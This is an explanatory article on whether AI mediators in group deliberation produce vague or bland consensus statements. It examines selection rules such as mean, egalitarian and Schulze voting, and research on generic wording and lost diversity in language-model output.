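# Vague consensus in AI-assisted group deliberation

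## What does it mean to call a group statement bland?

AI-assisted group deliberation uses language models, programs that read and write text, to help people who disagree find out what they could jointly accept. Participants usually start by writing down their opinions on a policy question. A model, called an AI mediator, then drafts a group statement, which is a short text meant to express what the whole group can endorse. The participants rate or criticise the draft, and the finished text goes to whoever has to decide, such as a council, ministry or company.

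AI-assisted deliberation is attractive mostly because of its scale. Citizens' assemblies typically seat between 50 and 200 people (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position*), whereas a model can read thousands of contributions at little extra cost. The worry is that a statement might win assent by compromising on every point, in wording so general that nobody has a reason to object, and so tell a decision-maker very little. Some developers of the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, share this worry. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, warns that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), however, participants in small groups rated the machine's statements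 as more informative than those of human mediators. The worry therefore needs testing, which requires a more precise definition of "bland".

### From written opinions to a finished text

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe an early system for drafting group statements in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked small groups of participants in the United Kingdom political questions, and each person typed a short paragraph in response. A language model used the question and the group's opinions to draft 16 candidate statements. A second model estimated how much each participant would agree with each candidate, and a formula combined these estimates into one group score for each candidate. Participants then rated the highest-scoring candidate, alongside statements from other versions of the system, for agreement and quality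 on seven-point scales.

One question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The first participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits, citing pollution, fuel efficiency, tyre particles and road deaths. The third thought the limits were "mainly fine the way they are" and approved of the reductions around schools and parks. The model used these opinions to write that speed limits "are currently appropriate", that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, and that people need more education about the effects of driving too fast, such as those on fuel use and pollution. The model's paragraph is fluent, but judging whether it is bland is harder than it looks.

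The Habermas Machine, which grew out of this work, adds a round of criticism in which participants comment on the winning draft and the model revises it. Other systems give the model a smaller role. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process run with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Participants answered prompts and voted on one another's answers. An algorithm selected the answers with support on every side, a language model condensed those into collective statements, and reviewers from the communities checked the wording before everyone voted again. Five demands each won at least 90% agreement among Israeli Jews, among Palestinian citizens of Israel, and among Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The demands became a joint letter to world leaders.

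### Embeddings, centroids and reward models

Much of the argument about blandness uses geometric language based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Bakker and colleagues used embeddings to sort their debate questions into 110 topics. One cluster of 25 questions, about food taxes, included both "Should there be a tax on junk food?" and "Should we remove all tax on food and groceries?" These questions propose opposite changes, but they were grouped together because they share a subject. Two texts can therefore have similar embeddings because they discuss the same subject, even if their writers want different things.

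The centroid of a set of points is their average. For *n* opinions represented by the vectors *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

*c* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose a café owner, a shopkeeper and a cleaner discuss the minimum wage, and two numbers from 0 to 10 describe each person's views: how large a rise they want, and how much help they want for small firms. The café owner is at (2, 8), the shopkeeper at (3, 9) and the cleaner at (10, 1). The centroid is (5, 6), which represents a middling rise with a fair amount of help. None of the three asked for that, and the cleaner is about twice as far from it as either of the others.

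Researchers on automatic summarisation have used centroids explicitly for decades. In *Centroid-based summarization of multiple documents*, the centroid of a cluster of news articles is a list of telling words, each weighted by its average count in the cluster and its rarity elsewhere. In one cluster, "belgium" has an average count of 15.5 and a rarity weight of 4.96, giving it the top score of about 77. *Revisiting the Centroid-based Method* (Gholipour Ghalandari, 2017) describes the usual next step, in which the program ranks every sentence by its similarity to the centroid and builds the summary from the highest-ranked ones. Such methods favour what the documents have in common, as *Mining both Commonality and Specificity from Multiple Documents for Multi-Document Summarization* (2023) observes. That is sensible for ten reports of the same event, but when the documents are ten opinions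 about what the law should be, it could discard the differences that matter.

"Centroid-seeking" describes a suspected pattern in a summariser's output, a tendency to produce the average of the views it receives. It is not a settled technical term or the name of a known mechanism inside the model. A modern language model writes new sentences instead of picking existing ones, and nobody has programmed it to average the opinions in its prompt.

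The remaining component is the reward model, which developers train to predict how much a person will like a text. In the system of Bakker and colleagues, it takes in a question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a score for how likely that participant is to agree. The training data came from people who each rated six candidates. Each person's ratings gave up to 15 pairs of statements, and the model learned to predict which statement in a pair the person had rated higher. Given the opinion of the participant who worried about pollution, it should score a draft that lowers speed limits above one that leaves them unchanged. A welfare function then combines the individual scores into one score for the group, for example by taking their mean. The reward model predicts only agreement. Bakker and colleagues collected separate ratings of quality and used them to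 improve the model that writes the drafts.

### Three complaints under one word

Three wordings on the minimum wage help to pull the complaints apart:

- **A.** "Everyone who works should be fairly paid."
- **B.** "The minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour over three years, with tax relief for firms with fewer than 20 employees."
- **C.** "The minimum wage should rise to $30 an hour immediately."

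Someone who calls a group statement bland may mean that its stance is central, near the middle of what the group's members want. They may mean that its wording is vague, leaving open what it would permit, require or rule out. Or they may mean that its coverage is poor, because it omits some people's views. These faults often occur together, which is presumably why people conflate them, but any of them can occur alone.

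For the café owner, the shopkeeper and the cleaner, B is central because it lies close to their average of (5, 6). Its stance is a compromise, but its wording is still quite precise. An employer could work out next year's wage bill from a timetable based on it, and a legislator could draft the law. C is just as easy to act on but sits at the cleaner's end of the range. C would be central in a group made up entirely of people who want $30 at once, because centrality depends much more than vagueness does on who is in the group.

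A is vague whatever group considers it. The café owner can read it as a defence of present wages and the cleaner as a call for $30. It has no exact position between them, and a reader asked to place it would probably choose the middle, having no reason to put it elsewhere. A is therefore bland in the strict sense of being both central and vague, so few people object to it and little follows from it. But a vague statement can also take sides. For example, "Employers have had their own way for too long" clearly supports the cleaner's side, though it doesn't require anyone to do anything.

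Coverage is distinct from both. "Workers need decent pay, small firms need to survive, and both deserve attention" includes something for all three people but does not specify what a legislator should do. If a fourth participant had talked only about rising prices, which B does not mention, B would have worse coverage, though its wording would be just as precise. Critics who care most about coverage are complaining about representation. Enríquez and colleagues note that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented in language models' summaries and in the text the models learn from. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes a project, led by the think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese consultation initiative vTaiwan, that started from the premise that too much emphasis on consensus might conceal the variety of opinions. Its team used language models to group related statements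 by theme and display them in a diagram, instead of extracting the popular ones.

At least one research group already scores some of these properties separately. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked students to draft policies that would win broad support, and graded the drafts on separate scales for specificity and for acknowledgment of competing concerns. The lowest specificity grade is for statements of pure aspiration with which "anyone could agree", and A would belong there. Their example of a one-sided statement, a rise in the minimum wage to $30, is very close to C, because it gives a figure but doesn't acknowledge the concerns of people who fear the consequences. Acknowledging a concern is a weaker test than coverage, since a sentence can mention small firms without conveying what any particular owner thinks. Still, the grades show that a statement can do well on one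 scale and badly on the other.

High approval doesn't reliably indicate any of the three faults. The peacebuilders ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first among their five demands, and at least 92% of each group agreed with it. They were self-selected peacebuilders, so the figure is weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians at large, but the demand is specific. Another demand, to recognise both sides' trauma, won 90% approval but is much vaguer, because it leaves open who should do the recognising and what would count as having done it.

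The speed-limit statement's stance is closer to the position of the two participants who were broadly content with the limits than to an average of all the views. Its wording is only partly specific, because it names the places where enforcement should tighten but no measure for tightening it. The clearest loss is in coverage. The second participant wanted lower limits, and the statement omits that conclusion but keeps the arguments for it as topics for public education. It also omits the first participant's wish to reduce some 30 mph limits. A critic who called the statement bland would have a point, but more precise language would not fix these omissions, since the statement could describe the enforcement in great detail and still leave out the call for lower limits.

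### The complaint before language models

None of these faults is unique to machines. In the Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, a panel of experts answers a questionnaire anonymously, sees a summary of the panel's answers, and then answers again, often over several rounds. *Exploring areas of consensus and conflict around values underpinning public involvement*, a 2014 Delphi study, records the criticism that the method seeks to force consensus and gives panellists no room to elaborate on their views. Its researchers modified the procedure in response and invited panellists to explain their views.

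Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, make all three complaints about the conventional Delphi method, though without separating them. They say that answers may converge on statistical averages (centrality) or "generalised statements" (vagueness), while the panel sidelines minority insights. They are proposing an AI-supported replacement, so they have some reason to present the older method unfavourably. But researchers who use Delphi panels concede part of the point. *(Con)Figuring out influence*, a study of decisions in hospital emergency departments, acknowledges that the approach inherently conceals dissent, and that participants may have changed their answers because they mistakenly believed the majority must be right. If that happens, the dissenting view is lost before anyone writes a summary.

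Committees that write their own text face similar pressures. From the late 1970s, the US National Institutes of Health convened panels to issue consensus statements on medical technologies. According to Baratz, in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*, a panel heard a day and a half of public testimony and then drafted in closed session until it agreed, sometimes into the early hours. Agency staff attended the drafting, partly to keep direct recommendations for specific individuals or agencies out of the statement. This rule made the statements less specific by design, because they could not name who should act. Speed and Metwally find a related weakness in the groups that write clinical guidelines today, which tend to omit the conditions under which a recommendation holds.

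Diplomats call deliberately loose wording that lets each side sign "constructive ambiguity", and they do not always consider it a fault. Konya and colleagues see it as a problem for their own work. They write that it is typically easier to find agreement across divides on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on concrete ones, which makes it harder to find common ground firm enough to support a peace agreement. They attribute this bias to methods that select statements by agreement alone. In their process, that selection happened before the language model wrote anything.

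## Why can maximising approval favour a vague statement?

Konya and colleagues suspect that selecting statements by agreement alone favours abstract ones. This suspicion concerns the selection rule, regardless of who or what writes the statements, so part of it can be tested on paper. In both the system of Bakker and colleagues and the Habermas Machine, a fixed formula picks the winning draft based on participants' predicted reactions. A different formula can pick a different statement from the same drafts and predictions.

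### The rules in use

Bakker and colleagues take their formulas from a single family of welfare functions. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the scores that a group's *n* members give a statement, the group score is

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + *u*₂^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α)),

where α, which is zero or more, sets how strongly the formula favours equal scores. With α = 0, *W* is the ordinary mean, and economists call the rule utilitarian. At α = 1 the last exponent has no value, so the family uses the geometric mean instead: multiply the *n* scores together and take the *n*th root. As α grows, low scores count for more and more, until in the limit *W* is simply the lowest score in the group. This is the egalitarian or Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for whatever is best for the worst-off member. Bakker and colleagues used the mean for their main results.

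*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the lowest-score rule as extremist by nature. The rule still appeals to people who design AI mediators because it leaves nobody out. For example, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compares drafting methods by how well their statements fit the least satisfied participant.

Organisers often report a simpler measure, the share of people who approve. Bakker and colleagues calculate it by dividing the number of ratings above 4 on their seven-point scale by the number of all ratings other than 4. A 5 ("somewhat agree") therefore counts as much as a 7, and neutral ratings are excluded.

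Tessler and colleagues explain that the Habermas Machine simulates an election by turning the predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts for each participant and combining the rankings with a voting rule such as the Schulze method. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. In the first, which runs four times, the machine draws 16 drafts and keeps the winner of the simulated election. In the second, the participants rank the four winners themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.

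The Schulze method first counts, for each pair of statements, how many people rank one above the other. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves that a statement that beats every other head to head is always the sole winner. Sometimes there is no such statement, because majorities prefer *a* to *c*, *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*. The method then compares chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. In one of that paper's examples, *b* beats *a* with strength 4, *a* beats *c* with strength 12, and *c* beats *b* with strength 10. The chain from *a* to *b* through *c* has strength 10, which is more than the 4 from *b* to *a*, so *a* places above *b*.

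### One group and three different winners

In this invented example, three cleaners, a teacher and a café owner rate the three minimum-wage statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Statement A is "Everyone who works should be fairly paid." Statement B is the rise to $15 over three years with tax relief for small firms, and statement C is a rise to $30 immediately.

| | Cleaners | Teacher | Café owner | Mean | Lowest score | Scores of 5 or more |
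|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | **5** | **5** |
| **B** | 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 3 | **5.2** | 3 | 4 |
| **C** | 7, 7, 7 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 | 1 | 3 |

Statement B has the highest mean score. A has the highest minimum score and the most scores of 5 or more. C wins a pairwise vote because the three cleaners rank it above both A and B and outvote the other two participants. The vague statement, A, wins under two of these four rules.

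Under the egalitarian rule, A wins because the café owner rated B only 3, and the cleaners' preference for B has no effect. A more precise statement could beat A under this rule only if all five people rated it 6 or 7, which is hard to achieve in a divided group. Under the head count, A wins because all five people mildly agree with it, while only three agree with B, though they do so enthusiastically. The head count would give A the same score as a detailed plan that all five people rated 7.

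A can win even under a rule less strict than the full egalitarian one. B still scores higher under the geometric mean, but only by 5.04 to 5.00, and A takes the lead once α passes about 1.2. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* also describes another way to build in equality, which is to penalise the spread of the scores. A's scores have no spread, so if the penalty is a multiple of the variance, A overtakes B when the multiple reaches about 0.15. A designer who wanted only a little more fairness than the mean provides could therefore end up with the platitude.

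The pairwise vote has the opposite weakness. It picks a statement that a legislator could act on, but the teacher rates it 2 and the café owner rates it 1. Chooi and colleagues call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" for this reason and doubt that it is the right method for finding common ground.

### How far to trust the scores

Adding up people's scores assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity. Their reward model gives limited support for the assumption because they trained it only on comparisons within each person's ratings. If the model scored every statement 3 points too low for one participant, the order of that person's preferences would not change, so the training data could not reveal the error.

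Such an error can change the winner. Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C at 2, 3 and 4 for one cleaner instead of 5, 6 and 7. The lowest scores are now 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so the egalitarian rule switches from A to B, the more specific statement. All three means fall by 0.6, so B still has the highest, and the pairwise vote doesn't change. The mean and the pairwise vote are safer here because their winners depend only on differences within each person's scores.

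One detail of the training could work against B. Before training the reward model, Bakker and colleagues discarded every pair of ratings that differed by a point or less, because this made training faster and the predictions better. Each cleaner prefers B to A by exactly one point, and the teacher rates the two equally. If these five people had supplied training data, the only comparison of A with B left would have been that of the café owner, who prefers A. A reward model might still learn about mild preferences, which B depends on, from other examples, but it learns directly only from stronger ones.

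Rankings avoid the question of whether scores are comparable, but they discard how strongly people feel. A cleaner scores C one point higher than B and the teacher scores it three points lower, but each preference counts as one vote.

The invented scores may also exaggerate how much the choice of rule matters. Bakker and colleagues tried the mean, the geometric mean and the lowest score with real groups, and found no reliable difference in how people rated the winning statements.

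### Where the middle of a group lies

The charge of centroid-seeking is about central statements, and it too depends on the rule. Put five people on a line from 0 (no rise in the minimum wage) to 10 (a very large one), at 1, 2, 2, 8 and 9. Suppose that each person likes a statement less the further it lies from their own position. There are at least three reasonable places to put the statement:

| Position of the statement | Sum of squared distances | Sum of distances | Longest distance |
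|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (median) | 86 | **14** | 7 |
| 4.4 (mean) | **57.2** | 16.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 (midpoint of the extremes) | 59 | 17 | **4** |

Squaring makes one large distance count for more than several small ones, so the two people at 8 and 9 pull the best position up to the mean. With plain distances, the median is best, because moving the statement from 2 to 3 brings it one point closer to two people but takes it one point further from three. If only the longest distance matters, the best position is halfway between the people at 1 and 9.

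A utilitarian rule picks the statement with the highest average score, which is not necessarily the one at the average position. It picks the average position, 4.4, if satisfaction falls with the square of the distance, but 2 if satisfaction falls in proportion to distance. A pairwise vote also picks 2, as long as people prefer whichever statement is nearer. The three people at 1, 2 and 2 would vote for a statement at 2 over any higher one, and the four people at 2, 2, 8 and 9 would vote for it over any lower one. On a line like this one, the Habermas Machine's voting rule therefore tends towards the median, so the winner would stay the same even if the people at 8 and 9 both moved to 10.

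The three kinds of centre also differ when opinions have more than one dimension. *On the concept of center for geometric objects and related problems* (2025) explains them through the problem of where to build a factory: a firm might minimise its average distance from customers, or its distance from the furthest one. The café owner, shopkeeper and cleaner from the earlier example are at (2, 8), (3, 9) and (10, 1). Their centroid is (5, 6). The point with the smallest average distance from them is about (2.8, 8.2), very close to the two business owners. The point that minimises the distance to the furthest person is about (6.2, 4.8), equally far from all three.

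The mean of a divided group may be a position that nobody holds. None of the five people on the line is within 2 points of their mean, 4.4. Chooi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which 99 voters like only position 0 and one likes only position 1. The mean is 0.01, which none of the hundred wants. They use the example to warn that some voting rules may pick a position no voter likes if they treat every point between 0 and 1 as a serious option.

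The empty middle can be a fair compromise or a useless one, depending on how much people will tolerate. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) represent each person as an interval on a line and assume that they approve of everything inside it. If each of the five people accepts statements up to 2 points away, three approve of a statement at 2, and nobody approves of one at 4.4 or 5. If they accept statements up to 4 points away, all five approve of a statement at 5. A rule that counts approvals will therefore choose the middle of a divided group only when the people in it are fairly flexible.

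A vague statement such as A doesn't fit on the line, because each person can read their own view into it, which in a sense makes it close to everyone. The distances can explain why a rule might prefer a central statement such as B, but to explain a preference for A, we need to consider how much approval a statement can lose when detail is added.

### The cost of adding commitments

In the simplest model, a person accepts a statement only if they accept every commitment in it. Suppose that each commitment is acceptable to 90% of people, and that accepting one has no bearing on accepting another. The share who accept a statement with *k* commitments is then 0.9ᵏ: 90% for one commitment, 81% for two and 73% for three. For five commitments it is

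0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

If each commitment in a statement is acceptable to 90% of people, independently of the others, fewer than half will accept a statement with seven commitments. Unanimous approval is even less likely: if five people respond independently, the chance that all of them accept a statement is 59% with one commitment and about 7% with five. Everyone accepts a statement with no commitments, so a system that maximised approval in this model would keep deleting commitments until none were left.

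The model explains the pull towards vagueness quite well, but all of its assumptions are open to challenge, starting with the assumption that objections are independent. Suppose that ten people in a hundred object to each of the five commitments. Then 90 people accept the whole statement if the same ten object every time, but only 50 do if a different ten object each time. The figure can lie anywhere in between, and the model's 59% is towards the bottom of that range. Political objections probably overlap a good deal, because someone who opposes a rise in the minimum wage is likely to oppose a fast rise as well. In that case, extra detail reduces approval by less than the simple multiplication suggests.

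Adding one commitment can also make another acceptable to more people. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would accept a rise to $15 on its own, and another 25 would accept it if small firms got tax relief. Adding the relief wins those 25 and perhaps loses 5 who dislike subsidies, so the longer, more precise statement raises support from 60 to 80. Negotiators rely on such package deals, and a method that scores each commitment separately will miss them.

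People may also put up with a clause they dislike. If they accept any statement where they can live with at least four of the five commitments, the share who accept it rises from 59% to 92%, slightly above the share who accept any single commitment. Ratings on a seven-point scale allow this, since a participant who dislikes one clause can drop from 7 to 6 and still count as agreeing.

Lastly, people might mark down a statement for being empty. If all five members of the wage group gave A a 4 instead of a 5, counting scores of 5 or more would pick B. The egalitarian rule would still pick A, because A's lowest score would be 4 and B's is 3, and would switch to B only if somebody rated A below 3. If everybody gave A a 6, the mean would pick it too, though the pairwise vote would still pick C.

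How people rate empty text depends partly on the question they are asked. Participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* answered "do you personally agree with this statement?", and a person can honestly agree with A while thinking it useless. However, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support in two large public discussions, so the assumption that vagueness is popular needs evidence.

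A statement can also win approval when it is irrelevant to the dispute. Blair and colleagues imagine a debate about AI in which everybody approves of "Historically most progress on AI has been made in academia". The statement is fairly specific, but people may approve of it only because they take it for granted, and it doesn't settle whether companies should publish their models. Blair and colleagues therefore look for an interval of the opinion line, and add up approvals minus disapprovals for the statements within it. Topics that attract many statements count for more. This helps if people write mostly about what is in dispute, but if they write many pleasantries, the method gives those extra weight.

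### Why the other drafts matter

Chooi and colleagues propose a rule that would protect minorities without letting every individual block everything. It uses the proportional veto core, a concept the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and smaller coalitions need a larger share. For instance, the members of a coalition with 30% of the voters must all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives.

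In the wage group, the three cleaners are 60% of the voters, so to block a statement they need to prefer more than 40% of the alternatives to it. They can block A because they prefer B and C, two of the three statements, to it. The teacher and the café owner are 40% of the voters and need more than 60% of the alternatives. They can block C because both prefer A and B to it. The rule therefore rejects A, the platitude, and C, the one-sided demand. Nobody can block B, since the cleaners prefer only C to it, and the café owner, who would need more than 80% of the alternatives, prefers only A.

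But suppose the model writes 16 drafts, of which 14 are rewordings of A and the other two are B and C. The cleaners now prefer only two of the 16 drafts to A, far too few to block it. The café owner prefers 14 of the 16 (87.5%) to B, which is enough to block B without anyone else. The teacher and the café owner can still block C, so only the rewordings of A survive, even though everyone's opinions and the rule are the same as before.

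The Schulze method would still pick C from the 16 drafts. It satisfies independence of clones, which *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) defines as the property that adding or removing a copy of an option does not significantly change the result. The Habermas Machine needs a property like this because its drafts are often similar, and near-duplicates could otherwise split the vote. The drawback, Chooi and colleagues point out, is that a statement insulting a minority needs only a slight majority to win, even if the model's other 99 statements are neutral and interchangeable. They add that the protection covers only exact clones, which every voter treats alike, so similar drafts can still affect the outcome.

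In their simulations, which used language models to play the voters, the Schulze method did less harm than this example might suggest. They measured the fraction of voters one would have to ignore before no coalition could block the winner. This fraction averaged between 0.3% and 1.1% for the Schulze method, depending on the topic, and was never above 0.14% for a rule based on vetoes. Each of the 100 statements in a simulation came from the viewpoint of a different simulated voter, so the pool was as varied as the group, which isn't guaranteed when an AI mediator draws all its drafts from one model.

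## Do language models drift towards generic wording on their own?

A selection rule can only choose among the drafts it receives, so it can't pick a statement as specific as "$15 an hour over three years" if the model never writes one. Bland statements might therefore come partly from the drafting, and a model might write generically even when nobody scores its drafts for the group's approval. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as summarising hotel reviews or writing essays, and only some of it involves people who disagree.

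### When the summary really was an average

In one older kind of system, a literal centroid produced generic text. In *Convex Aggregation for Opinion Summarization*, Iso, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied autoencoders, which pair an encoder that turns a review into a vector with a decoder that turns a vector back into text. To summarise several reviews of one business, these programs averaged the reviews' vectors to get a centroid, then decoded it.

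Averaging made the vectors much shorter, in the sense that they lay closer to zero. On the review site Yelp, a single review's vector had an average length of 9.97, while the average of eight reviews had a length of only 4.10. On Amazon the length fell from 10.15 to 4.17. Some shortening is inevitable, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out. If the eight Yelp vectors were entirely unrelated, the expected length of their average would be

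9.97 / √8 ≈ 3.5.

If the reviewers' vectors all pointed the same way, the length of their average would still be 9.97. The observed length of 4.10 is close to what unrelated vectors would give. Assuming vectors of equal length, it implies an average cosine similarity of about 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The reviewers need not have contradicted one another, because the average also shortens when one diner praises the soup and another praises the parking.

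Iso and colleagues found that shorter vectors decoded into shorter, less informative text. They measured information by how improbable the text was under a language model trained on the same reviews, so stock phrases scored low. In one of their examples, two different businesses got almost identical summaries. They suggest that each dimension of a vector carries a distinct piece of meaning, so a vector near zero carries little meaning in any dimension. Their evidence is a strong correlation between vector length and information, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

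Their remedy, COOP, averages only some of the reviews. Given eight reviews, it searches the 255 possible non-empty subsets for the one whose summary shares the most words with all eight. Human judges rated COOP's summaries more informative, at 28 against 18 for the plain average, on a scale from −100 (always the worst) to +100 (always the best). They also found 38.1% of its sentences fully supported by the reviews, against 35.4% for the plain average. But COOP becomes more specific by leaving some reviews out of the average. That may be harmless for restaurant reviews, but in a deliberation it could mean discarding a participant's opinion.

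This no longer applies to AI mediators. The two autoencoders had 13 million and 239 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by current standards. Today's chat models read all the opinions as one long text, instead of averaging them, and can draw on any word of it while writing, so if their statements are generic, the cause must be something else.

### Summaries of summaries

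*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* describes a wider problem called "opinion smoothing", in which a summariser merges varied, detailed opinions into a single sentiment.

According to that 2026 paper, the drift towards generic wording affects programs that copy sentences from their sources as well as programs that write new ones, so it is older than chat models.

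The closest direct test on a prompted language model comes from *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett, 2022), in which the model summarised about 100 customer reviews per hotel. The reviews were too long for the model to read at once, so in some versions it summarised them in batches and then summarised the summaries. The researchers scored a sentence about one hotel as more generic the more it also followed from the summaries of other hotels, so "The service was helpful" would score high.

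The two versions that summarised repeatedly scored 0.78 and 0.79. When a separate program picked out the most relevant sentences, so that the model summarised only once, the score fell to 0.76, and to 0.74 if the model also sorted the sentences by topic. Bhaskar and colleagues think the model generalised because repeated summarising forced it to reconcile disparate opinions. However, AceSum, an older system built for hotel reviews, was more generic than any of them, at 0.83. On shorter sets of product reviews, a second round of summarising lowered the score, from 0.60 to 0.55 for Amazon. The hotel result is a reason to be careful with batches, but only weak evidence that language models are inherently generic. Current models can also read far more text at once, which makes batches less necessary.

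Newer models still drop qualifications when they summarise science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when told to be accurate, three of the models made broader claims than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by human writers that a journal had published. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries.

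These texts reported findings rather than opinions, and a broad claim isn't necessarily vague. "The drug works", for example, is broad but clear. Dropping qualifications could still damage a group statement, because compromises often depend on them. "Tax relief for firms with fewer than 20 employees" means something quite different without the size limit.

### Probable words

Decoding is one possible cause. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and a decoding rule uses these probabilities to choose one. A rule that always chose the most probable word would favour conventional phrasing. Developers usually add some randomness through a setting called the temperature. A value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely words, and higher values give unlikely words a better chance.

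Cautious decoding accounts for some of the repetition in models' answers, but most of it seems to come from the probabilities the models assign to words. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times. They set the temperature to 1 and excluded only the least likely words, then compared the embeddings of each model's 50 answers to a request. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When they increased randomness by raising the temperature to 2 and used min-p, a decoding rule meant to increase variety, it was still above 0.8 in 61.2% of cases.

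The baseline similarity scores of 0.1 to 0.2 came from randomly pairing answers across the whole collection, so the two answers were usually to different requests. Any two metaphors about time will have fairly similar embeddings because they share a subject, so a fairer baseline would be 50 people's answers to the same request. The experiment also used open-ended writing tasks, with no opinions to summarise. A mediator's prompt contains different opinions for each group, which should make its drafts vary more between groups, though not necessarily within one.

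Repetition is also different from vagueness. A model that wrote "raise the minimum wage to $15" fifty times would be repetitive but specific. Repetition can, however, reduce the number of distinct drafts, which leaves the selection rule with few options.

### Familiar text

The probabilities may be narrow because of how people rate text during training. Developers typically begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and then adjust it using human ratings of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer as

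reward = usefulness + *t* × log *p*,

where *p* is the answer's probability under the base model and *t* is the weight that raters give to familiarity. (They also include a noise term.) Training seeks a high reward but penalises departures from the base model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The best solution then gives each answer a probability proportional to

*p*^(1 + *t*/β) × exp(usefulness/β).

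If *t* is zero, equally useful answers keep their original relative probabilities. If *t* is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, which shifts probability from the less likely answers to the likelier ones. For example, suppose a base model would write three equally useful wordings with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. An exponent of 2 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Among 16 independent drafts, the chance that the third wording appears at least once falls from 81% to 30%. So a good statement could be missing from the drafts before anyone votes.

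To estimate *t*, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each answer was under two base models. The estimates of *t* were 0.57 and 0.65, both well above zero, so raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear, well-organised writing may also be more probable under a base model. Some of the apparent preference for typical answers may therefore be a preference for clarity.

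Typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, doesn't always favour vague text. In the United States, "$15 an hour" is a well-known campaign demand, so the bias may well favour it over an unusual platitude. The bias is more likely to work against proposals that are both specific and unusual, such as a local compromise that only one participant thought of.

The same researchers measured the diversity of poems at successive stages of training one model, Tulu 3, with 70 billion parameters. Diversity, defined as 100% minus the average similarity between poems, fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. The larger drop came during fine-tuning, before the model had learned from any preference ratings, so typicality bias in those ratings cannot fully explain the loss of diversity.

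Loss of diversity is common but avoidable, and fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied compared with the target data, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can bring diversity closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

Prompts can recover some of the lost diversity. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers together with their probabilities, which kept the diversity of Tulu's poems at around 30% after preference training. The probabilities may not matter much, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. A model that returns near-copies when asked repeatedly for one draft may still be able to write a varied list.

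### Similar answers from different models

Using several models may add less variety to drafts than an organiser hopes. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For the metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers from 25 models formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

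Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. Developers may use overlapping training data, or train their models on text that other models wrote. If either is right, adding a second company's model to an AI mediator would add less independence than a second human drafter would. Their evidence comes only from open-ended writing, and it doesn't show that different models would turn the same opinions into the same statement.

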